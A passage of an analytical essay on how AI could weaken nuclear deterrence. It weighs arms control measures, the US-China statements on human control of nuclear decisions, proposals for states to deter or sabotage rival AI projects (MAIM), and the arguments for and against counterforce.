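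Goldstein and Salib describe a far more dangerous way to diversify. A weaker state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, hoping the smoke would ruin the world's climate. No missile defence could stop this, because the weapons would never be launched. But this would be close to Kahn's Doomsday Machine, and an accidental detonation could be as bad as a war.

Goldstein and Salib would rather have military and AI experts study the problem together. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes giving the Pentagon's AI office and its advanced research agency seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for American warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for AI researchers to help lead diplomacy too. These proposals would cost little, but outsiders would need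 access to secret data to judge whether a submarine is safe, and the same collaboration could improve methods for finding submarines.

### Notifications, hotlines and numerical limits

Agreements between rivals would have to start almost from nothing. New START expired in February 2026, ending the last limits on American and Russian long-range forces. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while the two governments worked on a new agreement. The Trump administration wanted a deal that included China, but no negotiations had begun by December.

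Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting arsenals because it has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia.

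The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests beginning with advance notice of missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. Russia already has agreements to give such notice with the United States and China. China and the United States have no such agreement, but China voluntarily warned the United States before testing long-range missiles in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a centre like those in Washington and Moscow, which exchange messages around the clock. The United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to reassure Russia that the American alert was not aimed at it.

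At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a crisis channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Notifications and hotlines are inexpensive and could stop a false alarm from becoming a war. They offer little protection against a deliberate disarming strike, because an attacker would send reassuring messages too. They also depend on good relations. The United States and China held nuclear talks in November 2023, but China later suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan.

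The United States, Russia and China could, more ambitiously, all observe New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. Beijing might therefore accept the limit, though it could become unstable without formal verification. The Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants all three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles.

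Limiting weapons does not limit efforts to track them, however. Suppose 10 per cent of China's 620 warheads would survive an American attack today, and better tracking cuts that to 5 per cent. Under a freeze, China would have 31 surviving warheads instead of 62. Without a freeze, it could get back to 62 by doubling its arsenal. A Chinese government that expected AI to improve tracking would have good reason to refuse a freeze unless the United States also limited its sensors or interceptors.

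### Limiting the tools of a disarming strike

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. A rival could check some of these limits far more thoroughly than others.

| Possible limit | What a rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in silos | The number of silos | Spare interceptors in storage |
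| Interceptors on ships | The number of ships | Which missiles are in the launch tubes |
| Interceptors in orbit | The number of satellites and their orbits | The purpose of each satellite, without inspection before launch |
| Radar satellites | The same | What software does with the images |
| Submarine hunting | The number of attack submarines | Where they go and what they follow |
| Computing for military research | The location and power supply of large data centres | What the chips are calculating |

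A treaty could help even if inspectors missed some violations. A state's window of vulnerability depends partly on how soon it notices a new threat, and limits on large equipment would give it earlier warning. These limits would give less warning if the other side could break out of the treaty quickly. MacDonald found that tracking mobile missile launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites. A cap of 20 would leave gaps, but a state could store 30 more in a warehouse and perhaps launch them within weeks. A rival that needed two years to hide its missile launchers would be exposed for most of that time, even if it detected the first satellite launch.

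Submarine tracking would be especially hard to limit. Arms controllers in the Cold War discussed sanctuaries, areas of sea where each side would promise not to hunt the other's missile submarines. Each side would have to detect quiet attack submarines to check that the other was keeping its promise, and a cheater would know where to look once a sanctuary was declared. Navies also want attack submarines in the same waters for conventional war.

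#### Why a leading state might agree

Pimpale doubts that a leading state would sign, because only its weaker rival would gain. He says arms control treaties have worked only when both sides bore similar burdens. Trump took a similar view of AI cooperation after the September summit. He told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and put the American lead over China at a year or more.

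The ABM Treaty shows why a leading state might give up an advantage that its rival can undo. The United States was ahead in missile defence technology in 1972, but McNamara's studies had already shown that Moscow could cancel most of what a large defence would gain. Giving up interceptors in space would also save $743 billion over 20 years, by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. If the US lead over China is short, a cap that binds China after it catches up may be more valuable to Washington than a few years without limits.

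*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that other governments might risk nuclear war to stop the United States from getting powerful AI first, if they thought their countries' survival depended on it. Washington would then benefit from proving that it did not intend to use AI to threaten their survival, which is close to Schelling's argument for reassuring a nervous enemy. But an agreement would probably not remove the threat that is hardest to check, software that searches photographs for launchers.

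### What the 2024 statement on human control covers

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had said this together. In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser described it as a basic principle to build on and said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand the decision to AI.

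The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not limit the use of AI to find a rival's forces, attack its command networks or intercept its missiles. An AI system could locate every Chinese launcher, plan the attack and recommend when to strike, and a president who then gave the order would still comply fully with the statement. The statement would rule out a system that launched weapons by itself, but it doesn't define human control or provide a way to verify it.

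Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons an agreement, because the two governments had only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. The United States had made a broader commitment in its 2022 policy, promising to keep a person involved in actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. Both militaries closely guard information about how they use AI.

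Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding would not restrict using AI to find targets.

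In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls human control necessary but insufficient. He wants technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports on how each military uses AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. Governments would have to reveal some of their best-protected secrets, and an audit that reassured a rival might also show it where to attack. An audit also would not prevent someone from changing the software soon afterward.

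### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

If states can't limit what AI does for an attacker, they might try to stop anyone from gaining a decisive lead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes doing this through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from an aggressive bid to dominate AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

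Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that ruin a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model. If that failed, a rival might attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Each country would have to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack, much as the ABM Treaty left cities exposed.

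#### Could anyone see the threat in time?

A state that plans to sabotage a rival's AI program has to know when that program is close to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit. The Modern War Institute compares the problem with 1949, when American and British aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over. The first superintelligent program is unlikely to produce comparable evidence.

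*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines MAIM's central assumption that outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of AI progress and stop it in time. That may be possible for a huge new data centre, but it would be much harder for a program that searches old photographs for missile launchers, which might run on ordinary military computers and be developed without any bid for general dominance in AI. MAIM could therefore prevent such bids and still miss an advance that weakened a rival's deterrent.

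*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the technology, but open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them.

#### Sabotage and preventive war

Destroying another country's data centres would be an act of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that most historical sabotage took place in wartime, and asks whether leaders would carry out the threat and whether repeated sabotage would be possible. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges in peacetime, shows that governments sometimes take the risk, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

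Sabotaging a rival's AI could be a bad gamble if it has to be repeated. Suppose a state sees a 10 per cent chance that the AI will eventually lead to a disaster as bad as nuclear war. One act of sabotage would cut that to 4 per cent but has a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. The total risk falls to about 7 per cent, so sabotage looks worthwhile. If the state has to do it three times to get the same benefit, the total risk rises to more than 12 per cent, which is worse than doing nothing.

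In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is most plausible when the leading state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. They see a possible role for carefully designed deterrence, but put more weight on cooperation.

Supporters of MAIM reply that their proposal does not create the danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that a race to superintelligence would tempt states to sabotage each other anyway, and that agreed measures could turn this impulse into something more stable. The reply is reasonable for covert sabotage, which governments will probably attempt whatever strategists write. It is weaker for attacks on data centres, because a government that has publicly promised to bomb one may feel bound to do so on doubtful evidence.

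### The case for pursuing counterforce

Lieber and Press argue that the United States needs weapons able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, because threatening cities is not always enough to deter an attack. A country losing a conventional war to the United States might use a nuclear weapon to force a halt to the fighting, especially if its leaders expected defeat to cost them their lives. Those leaders might not believe a threat to destroy their cities in reply, since they could then attack American cities. A threat to destroy their remaining nuclear weapons with accurate, low-yield warheads would be easier to believe. If deterrence failed anyway, the same forces could save many American and allied lives.

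Those who favour damage limitation also doubt that restraint would last. Armies want radar satellites, drones and better software for conventional war, and companies develop much of the same technology to sell. A state that stopped tracking launchers might find that its rivals were still doing so. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it wanted broader defences, and New START has lapsed. On this view, a government that refuses to compete gives up protection for its own people in return for a promise it cannot verify.

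This reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use one to describe the case for racing to build advanced AI. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

They reject this picture because racing brings its own dangers. Suppose those dangers reduce the payoff of any country that races by 1.5. A country racing alone then gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. If both race, each gets 0.5, which is still better than the 0 a country would get by holding back alone. Each country now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and to race if it doesn't. A promise to hold back, which could not hold in the original version, could now hold if each side could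 see that the other was keeping it. The argument for counterforce is therefore strongest for hidden software and weakest for large, visible systems such as interceptors in space.

The value of counterforce also depends on the opponent. A strike that destroyed 90 per cent of North Korea's roughly 60 warheads would leave six, which America's interceptors might stop if the missiles carried no good decoys. The same strike on China would leave about 62 warheads, far more than the interceptors could engage, and China can add more. Counterforce might therefore save most of the cities at risk from North Korea, but it would only reduce the damage from a war with China or Russia that would still be ruinous, and it would give either country a reason to build more weapons and prepare to launch them sooner.

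The ability to disable an enemy's nuclear command can also make a state less cautious. In Schneider's wargame, only teams with this ability used nuclear weapons. If the ability makes a state's threats more believable, that may be partly because the state has become more willing to carry them out.

Advocates of counterforce also have to decide how much to reveal. A hidden ability to find submarines or launchers could limit damage in a war, but it can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Once the enemy knows, it can change its routes, hiding places and codes. The Modern War Institute advises American officials to tone down claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to afford to dominate. This advice is awkward for anyone who wants counterforce mainly as a deterrent.
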